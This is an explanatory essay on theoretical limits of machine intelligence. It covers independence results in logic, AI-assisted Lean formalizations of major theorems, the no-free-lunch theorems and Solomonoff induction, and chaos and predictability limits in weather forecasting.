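Gödel's sentence G interests only people who study formal systems. Mathematicians have since found more natural statements that are independent of a standard system, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute them.

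| Statement | System that can't settle it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuum hypothesis | ZFC | No generally accepted axiom |
| Paris–Harrington theorem | Peano arithmetic | ZFC proves it |
| Laver's program halts on every input | Peano arithmetic, assuming axiom I3 | I3 proves it |

The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, calls it probably the most famous unprovable statement. Gödel showed that ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice, can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. Human insight hasn't settled the question either. Set theorists have argued about the hypothesis ever since, and some doubt that it has a definite answer.

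Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a statement that looks like ordinary mathematics but that these axioms can't prove. It strengthens Frank Ramsey's theorem that any large enough party includes a group of any chosen size whose members all know one another or are all strangers. Paris and Harrington numbered the guests from 1 and also required the group to have at least as many members as the lowest number in it. Peano arithmetic can prove this for relationships between pairs of guests, but it can't prove the general version, which covers relationships among any number of guests. ZFC proves the general version easily.

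The third example is a five-line program that computes a function found by Richard Laver. The function's first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. The only known proof that the program always halts uses I3, one of the strongest axioms set theorists have proposed. In 2025 Renrui Qi proved, assuming I3, that Peano arithmetic isn't enough to prove this. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes how a team at Peking University then used AI agents to repair details of Qi's proof and translate it into Lean.

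In this case software helped to show, from outside a system, what that system can't prove. Lucas had presented the ability to do this as the mind's advantage. Natarajan Shankar had already used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for the second in 2013.

Nobody knows what fraction of natural questions are independent of ZFC, and the fraction depends heavily on the subject. Independence is common in set theory and in parts of topology that deal with very large infinite sets. In number theory, the known examples mostly come from logicians who were looking for them, and none is a famous conjecture. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 can't provide a reliable rate, since a collection of solved problems is unlikely to include a question that no one can settle.

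### Two proofs in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test, because for 167 years nobody could rule out that it was true but unprovable. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. If it were false, a long enough calculation would show it. In the 2016 paper that introduced the 7,910-state machine, Yedidia and Aaronson also built one with 5,372 states that halts only if the hypothesis is false.

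On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The proof implies that that machine never halts. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent program checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

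Lean is a formal system, and Gödel's theorems apply to it. Its rules are somewhat stronger than ZFC. They can prove that ZF is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts, which ZF can't prove. They can't prove that Lean is consistent. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee is "relative to set theory", as the Lean and Mathlib communities put it, because it requires an assumption that Lean can't prove about itself.

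So far this has caused mathematicians much less trouble than ordinary programming errors. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions past bugs in Lean that let people prove 0 = 1. Programmers can fix such bugs, and several independently written checkers are unlikely to share one.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, cites Gödel's second theorem as one reason an AI can't fully verify its own predictions. But the theorem only stops a system from proving its own consistency. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, or checks by a different system.

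The other large result of autumn 2026 bears on Penrose's confidence in mathematicians' standards. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many trivial ones. One was in a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to depart from the published argument (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

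The theorem itself held up, which fits Penrose's view that mathematicians' errors are correctable, although machines did much of the correcting. But specialists had relied on those articles for decades, which fits less well with the idea that mathematicians' settled conclusions are beyond doubt.

These proofs show that two of the hardest theorems in mathematics can be proved in one fixed formal system, although incompleteness may still matter in practice. The obstacles had been the difficulty of finding the Riemann proof and the labour of checking the classification in full.

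### Proof and understanding

Penrose never denied that a computer could find such proofs. In principle, a simple program could find any proof in Lean by trying every possible text in order of length, so a machine-made proof can't refute him. This proof also wasn't the work of a machine alone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

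People still have to judge whether a formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definitions needed to state the classification take up around 5,600 lines, and as of 12 November, the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Checking definitions takes understanding, but that doesn't show that a computer couldn't do it.

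De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share. Alpöge published no readable paper, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. A version of only 76,000 lines of Lean appeared on 25 November, so much of the original length was unnecessary. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to absorb the ideas. The objection is a fair complaint about what people have gained from the proof so far, but it leaves open whether Claude understood anything.

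Gödel's theorem can't settle that question either, and it doesn't address consciousness. If Penrose is right that computers understand nothing, then a system without understanding did much of the work on the most famous problem in mathematics. In that case, a lack of understanding hinders doing mathematics much less than his argument suggests.

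## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general learner?

Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from a fixed set of axioms, but people and machines learn most of what they know from examples. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all methods of learning from examples do equally well on average, no better than guessing. He and William Macready then proved a similar result about searching for the best solution to a problem. People often cite these no-free-lunch theorems against the idea that one program could learn to do almost anything.

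### What the theorems state

A learner sees some inputs together with the right answers, and has to predict the answers for other inputs. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compares any two learners A and B that have seen the same examples d. His result is that

E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B),

where C is the fraction of unseen inputs that a learner gets wrong, and E is the average over every function from inputs to answers that fits the examples, each counted equally. For yes-or-no answers, both averages are one half. Inputs from the examples don't count, because a learner could simply have memorized them.

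Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, deal with the search for the input that has the best value, such as the cheapest of many possible designs. For any two search methods A and B,

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, m, B).

The sum runs over every possible function f, and P is the probability that the method finds the values y₁ to yₘ, in that order, in its first m trials. Any measure of success that depends only on those values is therefore the same for both methods when averaged over all functions. For example, a method that always climbs towards higher values finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than one that always heads downhill.

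Both results depend on counting every possible function equally. The search theorem also treats the function as a black box, which a method can learn about only by trying inputs. Someone who wants the lowest value of x² − 6x + 11 can work out from the formula that it is 2, at x = 3, without trying any inputs. Wolpert and Macready leave out branch and bound, a common method that discards whole groups of solutions after examining partial ones, because it uses this kind of knowledge of the function. They also compare methods by the number of trials and ignore running time.

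### Eight functions

Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, white, brown and red, and each is either safe to eat or not. There are then eight possible functions from mushrooms to answers. Two learners know whether the white and brown mushrooms are safe and must predict whether the red one is. One learner, the copier, predicts that red will be like brown, and the other, the contrarian, predicts the opposite.

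| White | Brown | Red | Copier's guess for red | Contrarian's guess for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| yes | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
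| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. A cleverer learner would do no better, because exactly two functions fit any given pair of first answers, and those two give different answers for red. The same argument works for any number of inputs, because half of the functions that fit the examples give "yes" for any particular unseen input and half give "no".

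Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a similar case in which a learner predicts three yes-or-no outcomes in turn. There are 128 possible learners and eight possible histories. Every learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

The mushrooms also illustrate the search theorem. A searcher looking for a safe mushroom finds one on the first test for four of the eight functions, on the second for two more and on the third for one more. Under the remaining function, no mushroom is safe. These numbers are the same whatever order the searcher tests the mushrooms in, even if each choice depends on earlier results.

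Search methods that all perform equally on average can still perform well. If every function is equally likely, each new trial gives a random value independent of the others, so any search method has a better than 99% chance of finding a value in the top 1% of possible values within 500 trials.

### A world without patterns

Learning does much worse than search in such a world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next digit still has an even chance of being 0. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz traces this point to Rudolf Carnap in the 1950s and describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalization of it.

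Kolmogorov complexity gives a measure of how disorderly this world would be. The complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A sequence of a million 1s has very low complexity, because a Python program of 18 characters prints it. Most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of n − k bits or fewer, so at most one sequence in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits or more. For 20 bits, that is fewer than one in 500,000. So if all functions were equally likely, a learner would almost always face one whose outputs looked like a long list of coin tosses.

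People couldn't learn in that world either. Even if bread had nourished someone every day for 50 years, they would have no reason to expect it to nourish them tomorrow. Wolpert's proof covers every rule that turns examples into predictions, including rules that no computer could carry out, so it would apply even to the non-computational mind that Penrose describes. The theorem therefore gives people no advantage over machines. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that anyone who assumes all functions are equally likely is in effect assuming that learning is impossible.

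A search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes a condition for this from work by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint in the early 2000s. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well if and only if shuffling the inputs always turns a function in the set into one that is also in the set. Only 15 of the 255 possible sets of mushroom functions pass this test. With ten inputs instead of three, fewer than one set in 10³⁰⁰ passes. Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to be among them. Shuffling all the points on a map of a mountain range, for example, would leave no slopes to climb.

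### How regular is real data?

The halting problem means that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all data, but the size of a compressed file plus its decompression program gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. If all files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of one compressing this well would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion. When they shuffled the data first, it compressed only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from patterns in the text rather than a wasteful file format. The difference was proportionally smaller for a collection of recorded speech, which compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 when shuffled.

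A learner benefits from these patterns only if its assumptions suit them. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some explanations of its examples to others. The copier and the contrarian have opposite biases, and a learner with no bias could not predict anything. Goldblum and colleagues argue, with support from several kinds of test, that neural networks favour simple explanations, which suits real data from many fields.

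In one experiment, researchers turned each row of several data tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into a small image with the row's entries as pixels. They then trained a network designed for photographs to classify the rows. It did well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the researchers could compress the trained network accounts for most of its accuracy.

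They also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula i × (i + 2). The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

Training on human text could explain that result, so the team also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These too produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complicated ones, which shows that some of the bias comes from the design of the network. But the team defined a sequence's complexity here as the length of its repeating block, so the test shows a tendency towards repetition, which is only one kind of simplicity.

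Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the right learner for each problem by testing the candidates on data it has held back. They are replying to another common argument from the theorems, that a human expert has to make this choice. For a program that picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, they calculate that, with 99% confidence, the chosen model's error rate on new data will be at most 3.4 percentage points above its error rate on those examples. Their formula gives 2.4 points, which makes their case slightly stronger. The calculation assumes that the new data comes from the same source as the held-back data.

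A single learner can also handle cases that seem to need two different ones. The team combined a small image network, which does better with little data, with a large one, which does better with a lot. They added a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one fitted the data better, and the combination did well on both small and large datasets. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases to build into a model.

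### Wolpert's objections

Wolpert thinks this kind of dismissal misses the point. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that he never meant equal probabilities as a description of the world. He uses them as a tool for studying what makes a method succeed, and the result he cares about most is a formula. The probability that a search method reaches a given level of performance is

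Σ P(f) × D(f),

where P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, and D(f) is the probability that the method reaches that level on f. A similar formula holds for learning. Everything about the world is in P and everything about the method is in D, so success depends on how well the two match. If the four mushroom functions in which red is like brown have a combined probability of 90%, the copier is right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%.

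So showing that the real world is non-uniform is not enough to justify any particular method. A world in which red is usually the opposite of brown is just as far from uniform, and the contrarian does better there. Wolpert proves that all search methods also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions P, with each distribution counted equally. Defending a method therefore requires stating which regularities the world has.

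Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learners on held-back data and choosing the one that does best. He compares it with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the one that does worst. The two methods are equally good when averaged over all functions. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but he points out that nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes cross-validation better.

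He gives a similar answer to people who appeal to simplicity. They assume that functions with short programs are more likely, then show that some learners do better. This is consistent with his theorems because it replaces equal probabilities with a different assumption. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the theorems apply narrowly, but argues that any procedure for choosing assumptions rests on further assumptions, which must be chosen in turn.

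Wolpert is right about the logic. The philosopher David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century: past experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past. But evidence can still count heavily against a patternless world. Suppose a program picks the best of 100 million models, and that model answers 90% of 20,000 fresh yes-or-no questions correctly. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who had given even a tiny probability to the regularities the model relies on should now be almost certain that they held for those questions.

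No amount of data can prove that the patterns seen so far will continue tomorrow. That doubt applies equally to people, such as a doctor prescribing penicillin or an engineer trusting a bridge, so it is no reason to expect machines to stop improving near the human level.

Some guarantees hold without any assumption about the world. Schurz proposes meta-induction, which means following whichever prediction methods have the best record so far. Learning theorists have proved that, over T predictions, the average error of a suitable weighted average of N methods exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln N / (2T)). For 1,000 methods and 10,000 predictions, this bound is 1.9 percentage points, whatever sequence of events occurs. But the guarantee is only relative to the best method, so if all the methods do no better than chance, neither will the average.

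Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, agrees that "free lunch" theorems exist alongside his own, but objects that Schurz favours a distribution that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies this, saying his method isn't tied to any particular distribution.

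### A learner for every computable world

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a learner that makes very weak assumptions. It assumes only that some computer program generates the data, and that shorter programs are more likely. A simplified version predicts a sequence of bits as follows.

1. Consider every program that outputs bits, in a language where no program is the beginning of another one.
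2. Give each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. In such a language the weights add up to at most 1.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, according to their weights.

This learner makes few mistakes on any sequence that a short program can produce. Each time the vote is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining weight, so after e mistakes at most 2⁻ᵉ is left. The program that generates the data is never discarded, and if it is k bits long, its weight is 2⁻ᵏ, so e can't be larger than k. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

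The no-free-lunch theorems still hold. A typical sequence of a million bits has no program much shorter than a million bits, so the guarantee is useless for it. Solomonoff's learner loses nothing on such sequences, because no other learner can predict them reliably either.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea to a system that acts as well as predicts, called AIXI. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as it observes the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter then proposed a measure of intelligence,

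Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(μ) is the total reward that a system can expect to earn in it. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Other systems may beat it in particular environments, but none does better on this weighted average.

No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's learner exactly. Doing so would require determining whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce another bit, which is a form of the halting problem. Approximations exist, but the obvious ones are far too slow. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits (roughly a dozen letters of text) to try as programs. An H100 chip would need 80 million years to go through them, even at one operation per string.

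Genewein and colleagues put AIXI at the upper end of a scale of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence is lower on the scale and matches a median person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is between the two, and should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The theory sets no barrier at the human level, and approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power. It does limit how little data a learner can need, because no learner makes fewer prediction errors than Solomonoff's on average over all computable environments.

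This upper bound is hard to use because nobody can compute the score of AIXI, a person or a language model. The scores also depend on the programming language that defines K. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, which makes little difference with a lot of data. It can matter a lot with little data, since for any environment someone could design a language in which that environment has a one-bit program. The choice of language is therefore another example of the hidden assumptions Wolpert described. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and add that AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world, since it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses the second problem.

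They also cite work from 2024 and 2026 suggesting that training a large network to predict text and other data approximates Solomonoff's method in a limited way, and that the approximation improves with scale. That would help explain why a single design can learn so many things. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and mention continual learning and robust planning as weaknesses of current systems.

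### Is intelligence a set of trade-offs?

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Wired* that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* quotes and answers his essay. Kelly says that no mind can be the best at everything, because engineers always have to trade one quality for another. He also says that a general mind will lose to specialized ones. As for an upper limit to intelligence, he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, explicitly connects this to the no-free-lunch theorems and argues that improving one mental skill tends to impair others.

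The theorems imply a trade-off, but the lost accuracy falls almost entirely on problems that nobody has. Of all the functions that give yes-or-no answers for 100 inputs, at most one in 2⁴⁹ has a program of 50 bits or less. If a learner predicted all of these simple functions perfectly, its average accuracy on the others would have to fall by less than 10⁻¹³ percentage points to keep the overall average at 50%. The theorems therefore allow a learner to improve at chemistry without getting worse at law.

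Other trade-offs are real, since memory and computing time used for one task are not available for another. The reply to Kelly argues that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. A machine has different limits, and it could switch between ways of thinking that interfere with each other in a brain.

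The reply also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. This is weaker evidence against Hoel than it seems, because it shows that some people have more ability overall, but not what happens when a mind has to divide its resources. Similarly, people with larger houses tend to have better cars because some people have more money, even though every household that spends more on one has less left for the other. Still, the correlation suggests that a machine with more resources could be better at many things at once.

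Kelly may be right that a specialized system will often beat a general one of the same size at the task it specializes in. That doesn't protect people from being outperformed by machines, since people are generalists too. A general system can also use specialized tools, for example by running a chess program instead of working out the moves itself.

He has a better case about a single scale. If every possible problem counts equally, all learners tie, so any ranking depends on which problems get more weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and an employer would weight problems quite differently. But a machine that outperformed people at every task on a list would rank above them under any weighting of that list. The weights would matter only if people still led at some of the tasks.

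## What can no machine predict, however capable?

Solomonoff's learner makes the best possible use of its data, but it can't recover anything that the data doesn't contain. Information theory has an exact version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. If a machine receives data about some source and computes a result from that data alone, the result contains no more information about the source than the data did.

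Suppose a sensor reports whether a valve is open or closed, each equally likely, and is wrong 10% of the time. Its report carries 0.53 bits of information about the valve, compared with one bit for a perfect report. No analysis of that report can identify the valve's position correctly more than 90% of the time. A second sensor would help only by measuring the valve again.

The inequality rules out learning facts about the world that have left no trace in the data, such as the contents of an unopened letter. It doesn't restrict deduction, because whether a theorem follows from certain axioms depends only on those axioms. Claude could therefore help to prove the Riemann hypothesis without any new measurements.

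### How many examples does a learner need?

Even when data is informative, a learner may need a lot of it. Suppose a casino wants to know whether a coin comes up heads 50% or 51% of the time. If it fixes the number of tosses in advance and wants to be right 95% of the time in either case, it needs about 27,000 tosses. Counting the heads is the best analysis, so a more capable machine would need just as many. Telling 50% from 50.1% takes a hundred times as many, or about 2.7 million.

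Learning theory has similar bounds for harder tasks, which depend on the VC dimension of the set of rules a learner chooses from. This is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible combination. The number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the VC dimension and in inverse proportion to the target error rate. iohanngrig's *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* presents this as a limit that no algorithm can beat. That is true only in the worst case, since the theorem shows that every learner needs this many examples for some rule and some mix of inputs, not for all of them. Neural networks have an enormous VC dimension but usually generalize far better than it would suggest, and iohanngrig acknowledges that theorists still can't fully explain why.

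Weather forecasting shows how far off an estimate of this kind can be. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old calculation that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now do it well with about 40 years of them. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today and see what happened next. A neural network can also learn about storms in one region from similar storms in another. The 10³⁰ years was therefore a limit on only one method, unlike the 27,000 tosses, which apply to every method.

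### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is a process that starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the leading digit. Someone who has measured the starting number to ten binary digits knows nothing about its value after ten steps, because those digits are gone. A faster computer can't help, because the value now depends on digits that weren't measured.

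More generally, an initial error ε grows to about ε × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how quickly errors grow. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size δ, its horizon is

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε).

Ganguly uses a formula of this kind to argue that no algorithm can forecast a chaotic system indefinitely. The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision with which the starting state is measured. Errors become about 2.7 times larger in each interval of length 1/λ. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by ln 1000, or about 6.9, of these intervals, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by only 13.8.

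Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, report that errors of the size found in today's weather forecasts double in about a day. At that rate, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend forecasts by about ten days, and another ten days would require another thousandfold improvement.

By this formula, sufficiently good measurements could extend a forecast to any length. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements help less in the atmosphere, because smaller errors grow faster. In turbulent air, a swirl half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time, and errors spread from it to larger swirls sooner by a similar proportion. Better instruments confine the initial errors to smaller swirls, but each halving of the swirls' width extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the largest swirl takes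 one unit of time, the times add up to 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds about 2.7. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it would limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast even with almost perfect measurements.

### Is the two-week limit on weather forecasts real?

The usual estimate of that horizon is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

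Selz and Craig tested the idea with a modern physics model, which calculates the weather from the equations of fluid flow. They ran groups of five forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and shrank the differences from the size of today's measurement errors to a thousandth of that. The horizon lengthened as the logarithmic formula predicts until the differences were about a tenth of today's errors. Shrinking them further helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In their most detailed simulation, tiny differences grew fastest around storms and heavy rain, and the energy in the differences rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. All the runs started from one date in June 2021, and the threshold for calling a forecast useless was arbitrary, so the levelling off matters more than the exact number of days.

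AI models have improved forecasts within those two weeks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reports in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that its AI system has errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics model for most of the quantities it predicts, out to 15 days. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model whose three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade.

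Vonich and Hakim used an AI model to challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They ran a forecast with GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could produce such a forecast in advance, because the method requires knowing the weather it is meant to predict. But if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should produce one that stays useful for that long.

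But the adjusted starting conditions may have been making up for faults in GraphCast. When the team gave them to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, which worked about as well. A correction with just 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model with 36.7 million, removed 71% of the ten-day error. A slight change can alter the whole forecast in a chaotic model, so a search that already knows the actual weather can find small adjustments that greatly reduce the error. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

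AI models may also be poorly suited to this question. Selz and Craig tested six and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit to predictability, and others showed one only because of numerical noise, which in two models vanished on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also reports that four recent models fail to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

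Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which is too coarse to include small, fast motions. They argue that this coarseness is also a major reason why the models forecast so well, because the models learn the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions amplify. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time has skill for 9.3 days, while the hourly version, which behaves more like the real atmosphere, has skill for only 2.0 days.

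A model without the butterfly effect can't show that the atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim fairly reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

| How researchers estimated the horizon | Days |
|---|---|
| Physics model, tiny starting errors (Selz and Craig) | 12–13 |
| Physics models that simulate storm clouds, middle latitudes | 17 |
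| The same, tropics | more than 20 |
| Average of many forecasts | about 23 |
| AI model adjusted in hindsight (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 |

The definition of a useful forecast differs from row to row, and the three middle figures are earlier results that Vonich and Hakim cite. Two weeks is clearly an estimate, not a theorem. iohanngrig goes too far in claiming that neither better data nor smarter AI could extend it significantly, though even the highest figure is only double the two-week estimate.

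Forecasters can look further ahead if they predict less detail. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It estimates, for example, whether a week is likely to be warmer than usual, and it matches the centre's physics model in weeks two to six. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and it beat the physics model on several measures in weeks five and six. Averages can be predictable even when details aren't. In the doubling example, nobody can predict the number after 50 steps, but for almost any starting number it is below one half half of the time.

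### Computational irreducibility

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle, computational irreducibility, which remains even when the starting state and rules are known exactly. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to work through all n steps.

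A standard example is Rule 30, which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. If only one cell is black at the start, that cell's successive colours look random, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting them.

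That doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. The resulting pattern is intricate too, but a formula gives the colour of any cell directly. Finding a cell's colour a trillion steps ahead requires comparing two 40-digit binary numbers, whereas running the rule that far would take about 10²⁴ cell updates.

Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no great shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that some problems can be solved in n⁵ steps but not in n². Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, which is similar to Rule 30, can run any program, so by Turing's theorem no algorithm can answer every question about what it will eventually do. These are worst-case results, and irreducibility is still a conjecture for Rule 30 itself and for most natural systems. iohanngrig lists protein folding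 as a plausible case, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the final shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold.

Irreducibility also doesn't prevent prediction if a computer can run the steps faster than nature does. Google DeepMind's weather model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so the quality of the measurements and the model limits its forecasts, not computing speed. Some systems that are irreducible in detail can also be predicted in outline. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that by grouping cells into blocks and ignoring some of the detail, they could replace many irreducible rules, including at least one that can run any program, with simpler, predictable ones.

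Ganguly also argues that no machine can work out its own forecast horizon for every chaotic system, but only sketches the proof. Forecasters can still estimate the horizon for any one system by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### Must a superhuman machine wait for its experiments?

Some writers infer from limits like these that no machine could advance much faster than its experiments allow. Laforte argues in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible* that a machine could do without real-world testing only if it contained a perfect simulation of the world, which would take infinite computing power. His example is materials science, where testing reveals properties that researchers had not predicted from calculations.

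This argument is against a machine that is always right, which is what Laforte means by superintelligence. He expects machines equivalent to millions of the best specialists working around the clock, which is enough for a system to be superhuman.

The argument is more convincing when it is about speed. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, and the data-processing inequality rules out extracting the result from data that doesn't reflect it. Even if a machine did all its computation instantly, the wait for the trial would remain and, by Amdahl's law, would determine how long the whole project took.

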